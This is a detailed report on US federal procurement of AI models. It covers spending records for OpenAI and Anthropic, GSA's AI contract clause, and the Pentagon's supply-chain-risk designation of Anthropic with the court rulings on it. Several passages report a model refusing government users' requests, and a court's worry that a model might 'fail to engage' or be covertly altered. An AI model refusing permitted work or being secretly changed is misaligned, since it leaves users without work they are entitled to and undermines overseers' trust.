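OpenAI's work for U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, shows how easily such an agreement can go unnoticed. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists a one-year agreement from October 2025 for "AI platform training", with all $3.5 million obligated at the start. That was 75% more than the department had obligated under the agreement that newspapers valued at $200 million. Poulson found only one earlier public discussion of it written by a person, a LinkedIn post by a company that analyses government purchasing. Paul Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command, sits on OpenAI's board. His seat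 is not evidence of wrongdoing, but outsiders need spending records to ask about such connections.

Classified work leaves even fewer public records. Agencies do not publish classified contracts in SAM.gov, and the clause on subcontract reports does not apply to contracts that agencies are not required to enter in the federal database. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The National Security Agency has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber attacks, with about half a dozen of the company's staff working inside the agency. USAspending.gov lists no contract between the agency and Anthropic.

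Secrecy on this scale is partly a choice. The Australian Signals Directorate, which does similar work to the National Security Agency, has disclosed two small contracts with Anthropic since May 2026, for training and software licences, according to Poulson. An agency can evidently disclose such a purchase and its price without explaining how it uses the product.

### Audits and ownership

Audits could fill some of these gaps, because auditors see invoices that the public does not. Universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments that spend $1 million or more of federal money in a year must have a single audit and file the results with the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, a public database that GSA runs. Auditors test whether the organisation met the conditions of its largest programmes. They do not publish a list of its suppliers, and the requirement does not apply to for-profit companies.

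When the government buys a commercial service at a fixed price, it usually has no right to audit the seller's costs. Prototype agreements under which the government may pay more than $5 million generally allow the U.S. Government Accountability Office to examine the company's records, but these examinations are not automatic.

Ownership statements help connect subsidiaries with their parents. When a company bids, it must name any company that directly controls it and the one at the top of the group. This makes it possible to match OpenAI Public Sector LLC to OpenAI. GAO has also linked most recipients on USAspending.gov to their registrations by identification number. The statements leave out investors without control, so Amazon's stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic would not appear.

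In 2026 the Pentagon proposed a stricter rule on foreign ownership for contracts and subcontracts above $5 million at any tier, according to Mondaq's *DoD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements To Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026). The proposed rule would cover lower tiers of subcontractors than the subcontract reports do. But it exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official finds a security risk, so most sales of AI models would probably be exempt.

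The statements do not cover a project company that receives a county tax break, because it never bids for a federal contract. The Treasury had planned to collect the names of such companies' owners, though not to publish them, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States.

### Tracing Anthropic

A search for Anthropic's federal money goes through these steps:

1. **The company's name.** Anthropic registered as Anthropic, PBC in March 2024, according to Sweetspot's *ANTHROPIC, PBC*, a commercial summary of federal data. One identification number covers its direct awards. For OpenAI, a researcher would also have to search for the subsidiary.
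2. **Contracts on USAspending.gov.** The Congressional Research Service found only the State Department award of $18,960.
3. **Other transaction agreements in SAM.gov.** HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* shows the Pentagon agreement of July 2025, with $1,999,998 obligated. The announced value was $200 million.
4. **Subawards to Anthropic.** Sweetspot lists none, although Palantir and AWS began offering Claude to national security agencies in 2024.
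5. **Descriptions that mention Claude.** These lead to the communications commission's $1 order. The contractor is Carahsoft, so a search for Anthropic as the recipient would miss it.

The total is $2,018,959, including the $1 owed to Carahsoft. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $2 million every 23 minutes.

The Congressional Research Service compared the $18,960 and the $200 million with Anthropic's revenue to suggest that losing government business might not hurt the company much. The comparison leaves out everything agencies buy through intermediaries, so it understates what Anthropic could lose. The conclusion could still be right, because sales through intermediaries would have to reach $470 million a year to equal 1% of Anthropic's revenue at the May rate.

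The records do not show what Palantir pays for Claude, how much agencies spend on it through their cloud accounts, or what the intelligence agencies pay. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon obligated more than the first $2 million, because the copy of that entry dates from August 2025. Anthropic and the cloud providers could answer most of these questions from their billing data. GSA could answer some of them, because it requires many sellers on its Schedule to report their sales, including the manufacturer's name.

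### Subsidy registers in Europe and Britain

The European Union and the United Kingdom also run public registers of subsidies, which are meant to show how much better off a company is because of public support. American award data mostly leave this out. For a cheap loan, that benefit is measured by the grant equivalent, but USAspending.gov shows only the loan's face value and its expected cost to the government.

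EU countries generally have to publish individual awards of state aid above €100,000 within six months, or within a year for tax relief. Most use a shared database run by the European Commission, and a few have their own. An entry gives the company's name, size, region and industry, the amount and form of the aid, and the authority that granted it. Since January 2026, countries have also had to register small amounts of aid that are exempt from EU approval, which are limited to €300,000 per company over three years.

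British public authorities generally have to enter subsidies above £100,000 in a national database, usually within three months. Unlike the American records, these entries have a legal effect, because a competitor normally has one month after publication to ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review the subsidy. A late or vague entry can therefore delay a challenge or make it harder to prepare.

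| | EU state aid register | UK subsidy database | USAspending.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | €100,000 | £100,000 | The purchase threshold for most awards |
| Purchases at market price | No | No | Yes |
| National, state or local tax relief | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, above the threshold | No |
| Subcontracts and subawards | No | No | First tier only |

Neither European register would be much better than the American records for tracing an AI developer through intermediaries. Both list the company that receives the subsidy, but not who rents its building or buys its electricity. If a French authority gave a data-centre owner cheap land and Mistral rented the space, the entry would be under the owner's name. If a start-up received £60,000 of free time on a British public computer, the subsidy would fall below the reporting threshold.

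Support on market terms does not have to appear in the register either, so Bpifrance's investment in Mistral would be absent if the bank paid the same price as the private investors. When an official decides that a deal is on market terms, the public will not find it there, and a competitor who might disagree has to learn about the deal some other way.

The European registers cover tax relief much better than US records do. US accounting rules call for local governments to disclose how much tax revenue they gave up through such deals, but not which companies benefited. Pike County's proposed exemption for SB Energy is public because the county asked for comments on it. A researcher looking for similar deals elsewhere has to search county by county, often under an unfamiliar company name.

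## Contract terms that bind a developer who did not sign the contract

An agency that wants a developer to protect government data, or to give warning before changing a model, usually has to require the companies between them to pass that duty down. Spending records can show that public money probably reached the developer, but they don't oblige it to do anything.

### How a flow-down clause loses force

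A flow-down clause extends a duty, such as reporting a data breach within 72 hours, down the chain one contract at a time. Each company owes the duty only to the customer directly above it.

Suppose a reseller buys an AI tool from an integrator, the integrator rents the model from a cloud provider, and the cloud provider pays the developer. Three private contracts then connect the reseller to the developer. If each independently had a 90% chance of including the required term (an invented figure), the term would reach the developer about 73% of the time.

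Reporting delays also add up. If every company has 72 hours to report a breach after learning of it, news of a breach at the cloud provider could take nine days to reach the agency. Careful contractors give their suppliers less time. If the cloud provider and the integrator each had 24 hours, the agency would know within five days.

Companies near the bottom of the chain also have little reason to accept new terms. A cloud provider and a developer usually sign one agreement that covers all their customers, and a reseller with a $1 million order can't make them renegotiate it. Even when every contract includes the right term, the agency depends on private companies to enforce it. An integrator whose product runs on one cloud is unlikely to sue the cloud provider over a breach that harmed only the agency.

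### Why commercial sellers carry fewer terms

A developer that sells the same model to millions of people on standard terms may decide that government business isn't worth a separate set of rules. Congress told agencies in 1994 to buy more commercial products, and the FAR has since exempted commercial sellers from most of the government's special clauses. A prime contractor has to pass on only a short list of them to a commercial supplier, on matters such as human trafficking and banned Chinese telecommunications equipment. It may add a few others that it needs to meet its own obligations.

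The FAR also ranks the documents in a commercial contract to settle conflicts between them. The description of what the government is buying comes first, and the seller's software licence comes well below it. GSA placed its AI clause, 552.239-7001, in the top tier, where it overrides the standard terms of the contractor and the developer.

That settles a dispute between the agency and the company that signed. A developer that never agreed to the clause can still enforce the standard terms against its own customer, the reseller or cloud provider.

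### The March draft

GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, as part of a planned update to the Schedule. The draft made the prime contractor responsible for every company that GSA called a "Service Provider", which for a reseller meant both the cloud provider and the developer. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) noted that the draft did not require the prime contractor to flow its terms down to those companies.

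This was convenient for the agency, which could hold one company responsible and did not need to know what the private contracts contained. The reseller carried the risk, since it would be in breach if the developer broke a rule, even one the developer had never heard of.

The draft also gave the government a licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the contractor's or the developer's own policies, though GSA added that nobody had to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. These provisions conflict. Some refusals come from filters that a company can switch off, but many come from training, and the draft prohibited those too without requiring anyone to change the weights that produce them.

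GSA wrote this during the government's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. The licence would have extended a similar demand to civilian purchasing. But if a developer had cut off an agency for breaking its usage policy, the agency's claim would have been against the reseller.

The draft allowed contractors and their providers to use only American AI systems, which it defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". It banned any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. That would have excluded Canada's Cohere. Taken literally, it would also have excluded most American models, because they rely on some European open-source software.

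An agency and its contractor could renegotiate the licence for a particular order, but could not change the American-only rule, the contractor's responsibility for its providers, or a set of terms on "unbiased AI".

GSA first gave companies two weeks to comment. On 19 March it extended the deadline to 3 April and took the clause out of the planned update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Wiley also noted that the draft did not mention vendors' standard commercial terms. GSA (2026) promised to consider the comments but not to reply to them.

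### The June request for comments

The revised draft of 17 June was not binding. The notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), is a "Proposal; request for comments", although the Federal Register files it under proposed rules and much of the press called it a proposed rule. GSA wanted feedback before choosing its next step, which could be a formal rule or a quicker change to its own policy. It held a listening session in July and took comments until 3 August.

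The June draft replaced the single "Service Provider" with four roles. The integrator's role, for example, covered whoever writes the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. The prime contractor had to pass down a companion clause for each role and exercise due diligence over the companies in all four. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements applied to the whole supply chain, including companies that were not party to the prime contract.

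The licence became much narrower, allowing the government to use the model only for the purposes in the contract or order, and only with features the company already sold commercially. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors had to "maximize" their use of models that US companies develop, manage and operate, but could include incidental foreign components that posed no security risk. The draft also exempted models inside common commercial products such as word processors.

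The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence and the more flexible approach to foreign ownership. But it called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

GSA asked commenters whether the draft dealt with the risk that changes to a model "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" while the contracting company stayed the same. The question shows why GSA wanted to bind companies other than the prime contractor. The risk is real because a reseller's contract stays the same when a developer retrains its model or comes under foreign control.

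### The clause in force since October

GSA issued the final text on 28 September 2026 as a class deviation, an agency's decision to depart from its standard regulations for a whole category of contracts. The deviation took effect on 19 October and applies to new GSA solicitations. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned a 6 November update to add the clause to the Schedule, according to Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

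GSA has yet to hold a formal rulemaking with another round of comments, and it has set no date for one. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) therefore has the wrong title, but its comparison of the two texts is useful. Until GSA finishes that process or withdraws the deviation, the clause operates as policy.

It now covers purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It does not apply if the contractor uses a model only for its own back-office work, or if the model is incidental to the product.

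The biggest change is in the flow-down. The June draft assigned duties by a company's role, but the final clause imposes them on subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, and only to the extent that they handle government data. It defines a subcontractor as any supplier, distributor or vendor that provides something in connection with the contract and handles that data. This is much broader than the definition in the FAR's rule on reporting subcontracts, which leaves out general supplier agreements. A cloud provider may therefore be a subcontractor under the AI clause but not under the reporting rule.

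The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to check its subcontractors before choosing them and while they work. It can show this with the flow-down terms, written attestations from the subcontractors, and records of its own checks. An attestation is easier to get than a renegotiated contract, and a false one may make a company liable for false claims against the government.

GSA left at least one gap in the clause, which, according to Mondaq, still refers to the four roles but no longer defines them or includes their companion clauses.

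### Where the American and "unbiased" terms came from

GSA's most disputed terms build on the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025. It told agencies to maximise their use of AI developed and produced in the United States, avoid dependence on one vendor, and stop contractors from training models on government data without permission. The March draft cited the memorandum for its definition of American AI but replaced the memorandum's preference with a ban on other AI. In June GSA went back to the memorandum's verb, "maximise".

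The final clause keeps the preference. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it also requires contractors to disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. On a plain reading, this could cover a model that an American developer adjusted to comply with the European Union's AI Act.

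The "unbiased AI" terms come from a July 2025 executive order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas", and from budget office guidance issued that December. Under the March draft, contractors had to make sure a model did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The June draft kept the principle without that example.

The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman greeted the change with "Hallelujah" but noted that the executive order limits how far GSA can go, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Contractors must still supply documents about the unbiased AI principles on request, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited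 ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody can be sure what that phrase means.

### One order, four companies

Suppose an agency uses the Schedule to order a tool for searching and summarising its documents, and the tool comes through the same chain of reseller, integrator, cloud provider and developer.

| Company | Role in the June draft | What it owes under the final clause | To whom |
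|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Prime contractor | Every duty in the clause | The agency |
| Integrator | System integrator | The duties that apply to the data it handles | The reseller |
| Cloud provider | System operator | The duties that apply to the data it handles | The integrator |
| Developer | Developer | Nothing, unless it handles the agency's data | The cloud provider, if so |

The last row matters most because the clause does not require anyone to pass its terms down to the developer if the cloud provider runs the model on its own servers and the developer never sees the agency's documents or questions. The June draft would have given the developer its own companion clause.

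The clause still covers a developer if its staff review suspicious prompts for misuse, because they are then handling government data, or if it hosts the service itself. Anthropic, for example, would handle an agency's data directly if the agency bought Claude for Government through Carahsoft. Whether the clause covers a developer can therefore depend on how the agency buys its model.

The reseller still owes the agency information that only the developer has. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that the reseller must give 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a model. If the developer retires one, the reseller must tell the agency within five business days of the developer's notice and make its best efforts to provide the successor. The reseller also has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails, according to FedScoop's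 *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

Developers announce when they retire a model, but they may not announce that a guardrail has been weakened. A reseller can't report a change it doesn't know about, so a sensible reseller would ask the integrator for a contractual promise to pass on such news, and the integrator would ask the cloud provider for the same. The cloud provider may offer only its standard release notes.

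The reseller bears the financial risk first. If the agency terminates the order for cause, the reseller, as the contractor, may have to pay the cost of taking the system out of use, up to 25% of the order's value. On a $1 million order, that is up to $250,000. At the invented 5% margin used earlier, the reseller would earn $50,000 on the sale, so one termination could cost it the margin on five such orders. It can recover the money only if its contract with the integrator allows it to.

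The government also kept the right to suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. This right is probably the agency's best means of influencing a developer that has not signed the contract, because under token pricing the developer's income from the agency stops as soon as the agency stops using the model. The threat of suspension is weaker where the agency's staff depend on the model.

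### Palantir and the problem of control

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft by the August deadline. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were especially worried about models that a contractor supplies but did not make. Microsoft has a stake in this issue because its cloud hosts other companies' models as well as its own.

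Palantir called it "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that a platform could meet the clause's standards for models it doesn't control. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and Palantir argued that a platform is not responsible under established procurement law for every aspect of how such a system behaves.

Prime contractors often answer for things they don't control, and this is the usual argument for holding them responsible for a developer's model. A builder, for example, has to replace a faulty beam even though it doesn't run the steel mill. But the builder can test the beam against a specification before installing it, and the mill can't alter it afterwards. A developer can change a hosted model while the agency is using it, and no test covers every question an official might ask.

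Palantir is right that a platform should not guarantee how someone else's model behaves. Its argument is weaker if it wants to avoid all responsibility, because the platform chooses which model to offer, writes the instructions, sets the filters and can switch to a competitor's model. The agency can do none of this without the platform's help. It is reasonable to require the platform to check its suppliers, report what it learns and replace a model that fails.

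The final clause moves partway towards that position. The accuracy duty now requires reasonable efforts, and the deadline for reporting a material violation starts when the contractor actually knows of it. A GSA spokesperson said the changes were meant to reduce duplicated paperwork, clarify duties and make the clause more workable for commercial companies. But the prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. The clause also still overrides commercial agreements, and Mondaq expects complaints about this to continue.

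Palantir also asked GSA to withdraw the clause, arguing that the agency has no independent authority to make a rule for the whole government. This argument looks weaker, because the clause belongs to GSA's own regulation and governs GSA's contracts, although agencies across the government buy through them. The Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI do not include the clause unless the department chooses to add it. Some companies warned GSA that they might sell outside its contracts, and an agency that wants fewer conditions on a developer could also buy outside them.

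### Publishers of open-weight models

A contractor using an open-weight model downloads the file, accepts a standard licence and runs the model on its own or rented computers. The publisher usually receives no money and does not know who the user is. There is no supply contract to which a flow-down clause could be added, so a contractor bound by the June draft could have complied only by avoiding such models.

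Nvidia made this objection, and added that the draft put duties on publishers that might never receive any government data. It also pointed to a July 2026 letter in which more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and OpenAI, called for protecting open-weight models. Nvidia gains from the spread of these models because it sells the chips that run them, but its argument is correct as far as data is concerned. If an agency's documents never leave an approved US data centre, the publisher of the weights cannot leak them.

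"Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer. GSA's final clause adopts nearly that rule. A model publisher that never handles government data is not a subcontractor, and the contractor does not have to obtain its signature.

GSA also does not require contractors to pass down the terms on origin, ownership and foreign control for open-source components or for a "Fully Open Model", whose publisher has released its weights, code, and training, validation and testing data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes models of roughly this kind. Most widely used open models, such as Meta's Llama, come without their training data, and GSA made no such exception for open-weight models.

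The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can search published training data for deliberate manipulation but can learn little from the weights alone about why a model behaves as it does. It matters mainly when a company in the chain both supplies an open-weight model and handles government data, for example by hosting the model it published.

The contractor's own duties apply even when no terms flow down to the developer. An integrator that builds a tool on an open-weight model from Alibaba must still show that it has maximised its use of American systems and investigate whether anyone changed the model to satisfy the Chinese government. Alibaba has no contract with the integrator and no duty to answer its questions, so the integrator would have to rely on its own tests and on what Alibaba has published.

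## Orders that exclude a developer from government supply chains

An exclusion order requires agencies and contractors to stop using a developer's products, even if the developer has no contract with the government. The government directs the order at the buyers, so it takes effect without anyone's agreement. A flow-down clause, by contrast, reaches a developer only if every company above it in the contract chain passes the clause on.

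### How far an exclusion can reach

Exclusions differ in how much of a contractor's business they cover:

- A contract-only ban keeps the product out of work for the government. The contractor may still use it for its other customers.
- A company-wide ban stops the government from contracting with any company that uses the product anywhere in its business.
- A no-dealings ban forbids contractors to do any business with the excluded company, including selling to it.

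The difference matters a lot to an AI developer because its customers, suppliers and shareholders are often the same few companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Under a contract-only ban on Claude, they would have to keep it out of that work but could otherwise carry on as before. Under a company-wide ban, they would have to stop using Claude themselves or give up their government contracts. A no-dealings ban would also stop them from renting Anthropic the computers that run Claude.

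Congress authorised a company-wide ban in section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. The ban covers equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, and from three Chinese makers of radios and cameras. The first part, in force since August 2019, stops agencies from buying systems that depend on this equipment. The second part, in force since August 2020, stops agencies from contracting with any company that uses it, even if that use is unrelated to government work. For example, a firm that sells furniture to the Army could lose its contract for using Huawei routers in a sales office in Madrid.

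Section 889 is still much narrower than a no-dealings ban. It restricts what a contractor uses, so it does not itself stop the contractor from selling to Huawei. The company-wide part also applies only to the prime contractor, because the FAR clause does not require subcontractors to accept it. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it by name without a trial, but a federal judge in Texas ruled in 2020 that the law protected government networks and was not a punishment.

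Agencies ordinarily exclude American companies by suspending or debarring them. An agency suspends a company while it investigates suspected misconduct, and can debar it, usually for up to three years, for reasons such as fraud or serious failure to perform. The company gets notice of a proposed debarment and a chance to respond. Either measure stops new contracts across the executive branch. It also stops other contractors from giving the company subcontracts above $45,000, except for off-the-shelf commercial products. If Anthropic were debarred, it could therefore probably still sell standard Claude subscriptions to defence contractors.

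### The directives of 27 February

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract term. For about two years, the military had used Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used the models deployed on military systems, and could not change them or shut them off.

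In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

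On 26 February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused. The next afternoon President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Defense Department would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted on X that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that took effect at once.

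GSA quickly suspended Claude on its own AI platform, and State Department staff were soon told to cancel everything with Anthropic "and strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

### Two designations under two laws

After the posts, Hegseth signed determinations under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letters the next day. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen on 1 September, and to apply the ban to contractors. According to Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before.

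| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy or contractors use for them |
| Where the company sues | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
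| Position in early December 2026 | Set aside by the California court | In force for Defense Department contracts |

Congress passed the first law because it feared that foreign suppliers might sabotage military systems. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both laws authorise contract-only bans and require the official to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no "less intrusive measures" are reasonably available.

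The 2018 law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to file two cases, which it did on 9 March. The California case also covered the president's directive and Hegseth's post, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

### The March injunction and the refusal in Washington

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. It blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still move to another supplier by lawful means.

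The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation, without deciding whether the designation was lawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. But it agreed to hear the case quickly, and heard argument on 19 May.

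The two orders left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon work but free to sell to other agencies. MeriTalk reported at the time that defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. On 3 June the department reconsidered and confirmed its designation. Anthropic then filed a second petition to make sure the court would also review the new decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

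### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every issue. The government had conceded that no statute supported the ban on "any commercial activity", but asked the court to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it. Lin refused, because the department could enforce the ban by quietly declining to work with companies that ignored it. Law firms had already warned clients to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

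The section 3252 designation failed because Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts. The law covers the risk that an adversary "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the Pentagon tested each model before using it.

The department had also dropped its claim that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation, which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had made to the court in March. By the summer the government was arguing only that a future version might contain hidden changes, and it did not dispute that the department decides when to install a new version.

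The procedure was also flawed. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by labelling it a security risk without first giving it a chance to respond.

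The First Amendment holding reaches furthest, because it does not depend on the wording of any procurement law. A company claiming retaliation for its speech has to show three things:

1. The Constitution protects what it said. Lin held that Anthropic's public arguments about military AI qualified, even though they concerned a contract under negotiation.
2. The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government did not dispute this.
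3. The speech was a substantial reason for the response. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and Michael's assessment said the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech. It argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was a sufficient reason. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted similar restrictions for two years, and that Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

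Michael's assessment is strong evidence for Anthropic because it lists press statements among the reasons for the designation. The government's best evidence is that Hegseth's ultimatum linked the designation to the contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused. But newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, so anger about publicity could still have been a motive.

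Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, though she ruled for the company on other claims. Five agencies, including HHS and NASA, avoided liability on one claim because they had taken only interim steps. The ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" and "deny"

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation 2–1. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk exists when someone could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic argued that the whole definition is about people with bad intentions.

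Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed. He read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Neither definition requires a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it arranges how Claude works and declines to allow some uses. Katsas therefore thought manipulation was a "certainty", though he accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

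The majority pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from government users, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. So, in its view, the department could reasonably worry that a critical system might, in Katsas's words, "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

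Both episodes look weaker in the California record. The refusals came in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to the overseas operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates, after the government dropped its claim about interference with deployed models.

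Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who deceive the government. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

Henderson's reading is better, though the majority has respectable arguments from the text. Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and wrote "any person" where the older law says "adversary". But a catch-all phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" normally takes some of its meaning from the words before it, which here include "sabotage". The majority's definitions would also cover an accounting program that stops working when its licence expires, because the seller has set it up to block a use. If almost every software company fits the definitions, the only real limits left are the findings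 on necessity and less intrusive measures, and the court defers heavily to the Pentagon on those.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the government on practical grounds, arguing that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk in war even if it intends no sabotage. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may decline to buy Claude, and this risk is a good reason to do so, but it is a weaker reason for using an exclusion law against the company.

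The Pentagon can decline to sign a contract with Anthropic and still receive Claude inside Palantir's software. The government told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers were inadequate for dealing with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his assessment and that existing subcontractor rules seemed able to handle it. The Pentagon could also have required in its contract with Palantir that the system not use Claude.

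### Whether both rulings can stand

The rulings' statutory interpretations are compatible because they concern two different laws, one that applies to an "adversary" and another that applies to "any person". The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, and that prompt notice and a later chance to object satisfied due process.

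The courts may have differed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the president's post and the no-dealings ban as well as a designation, and a ban on all commercial activity is hard to explain as a choice of supplier. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower section 4713 decision. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day after the same dispute, and the two courts still disagreed about the motive.

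Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued in its petition that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

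By late November, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the government's argument that little is at stake is hard to accept because the ruling could apply to any company that restricts how agencies use its software.

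The section 4713 designation remains in force for now, but it applies only to Defense Department contracts. Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the other designation, so civilian agencies can still buy Claude.

### How the order reaches contractors

By July 2026 contractors were receiving requests to identify Anthropic's products, remove them and certify that they had done so. According to Mayer Brown, the requests differed between agencies and even between offices of the same agency. Some had the contractor tick a box to state that it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products in a contract. The firm had seen one worded so unclearly that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box.

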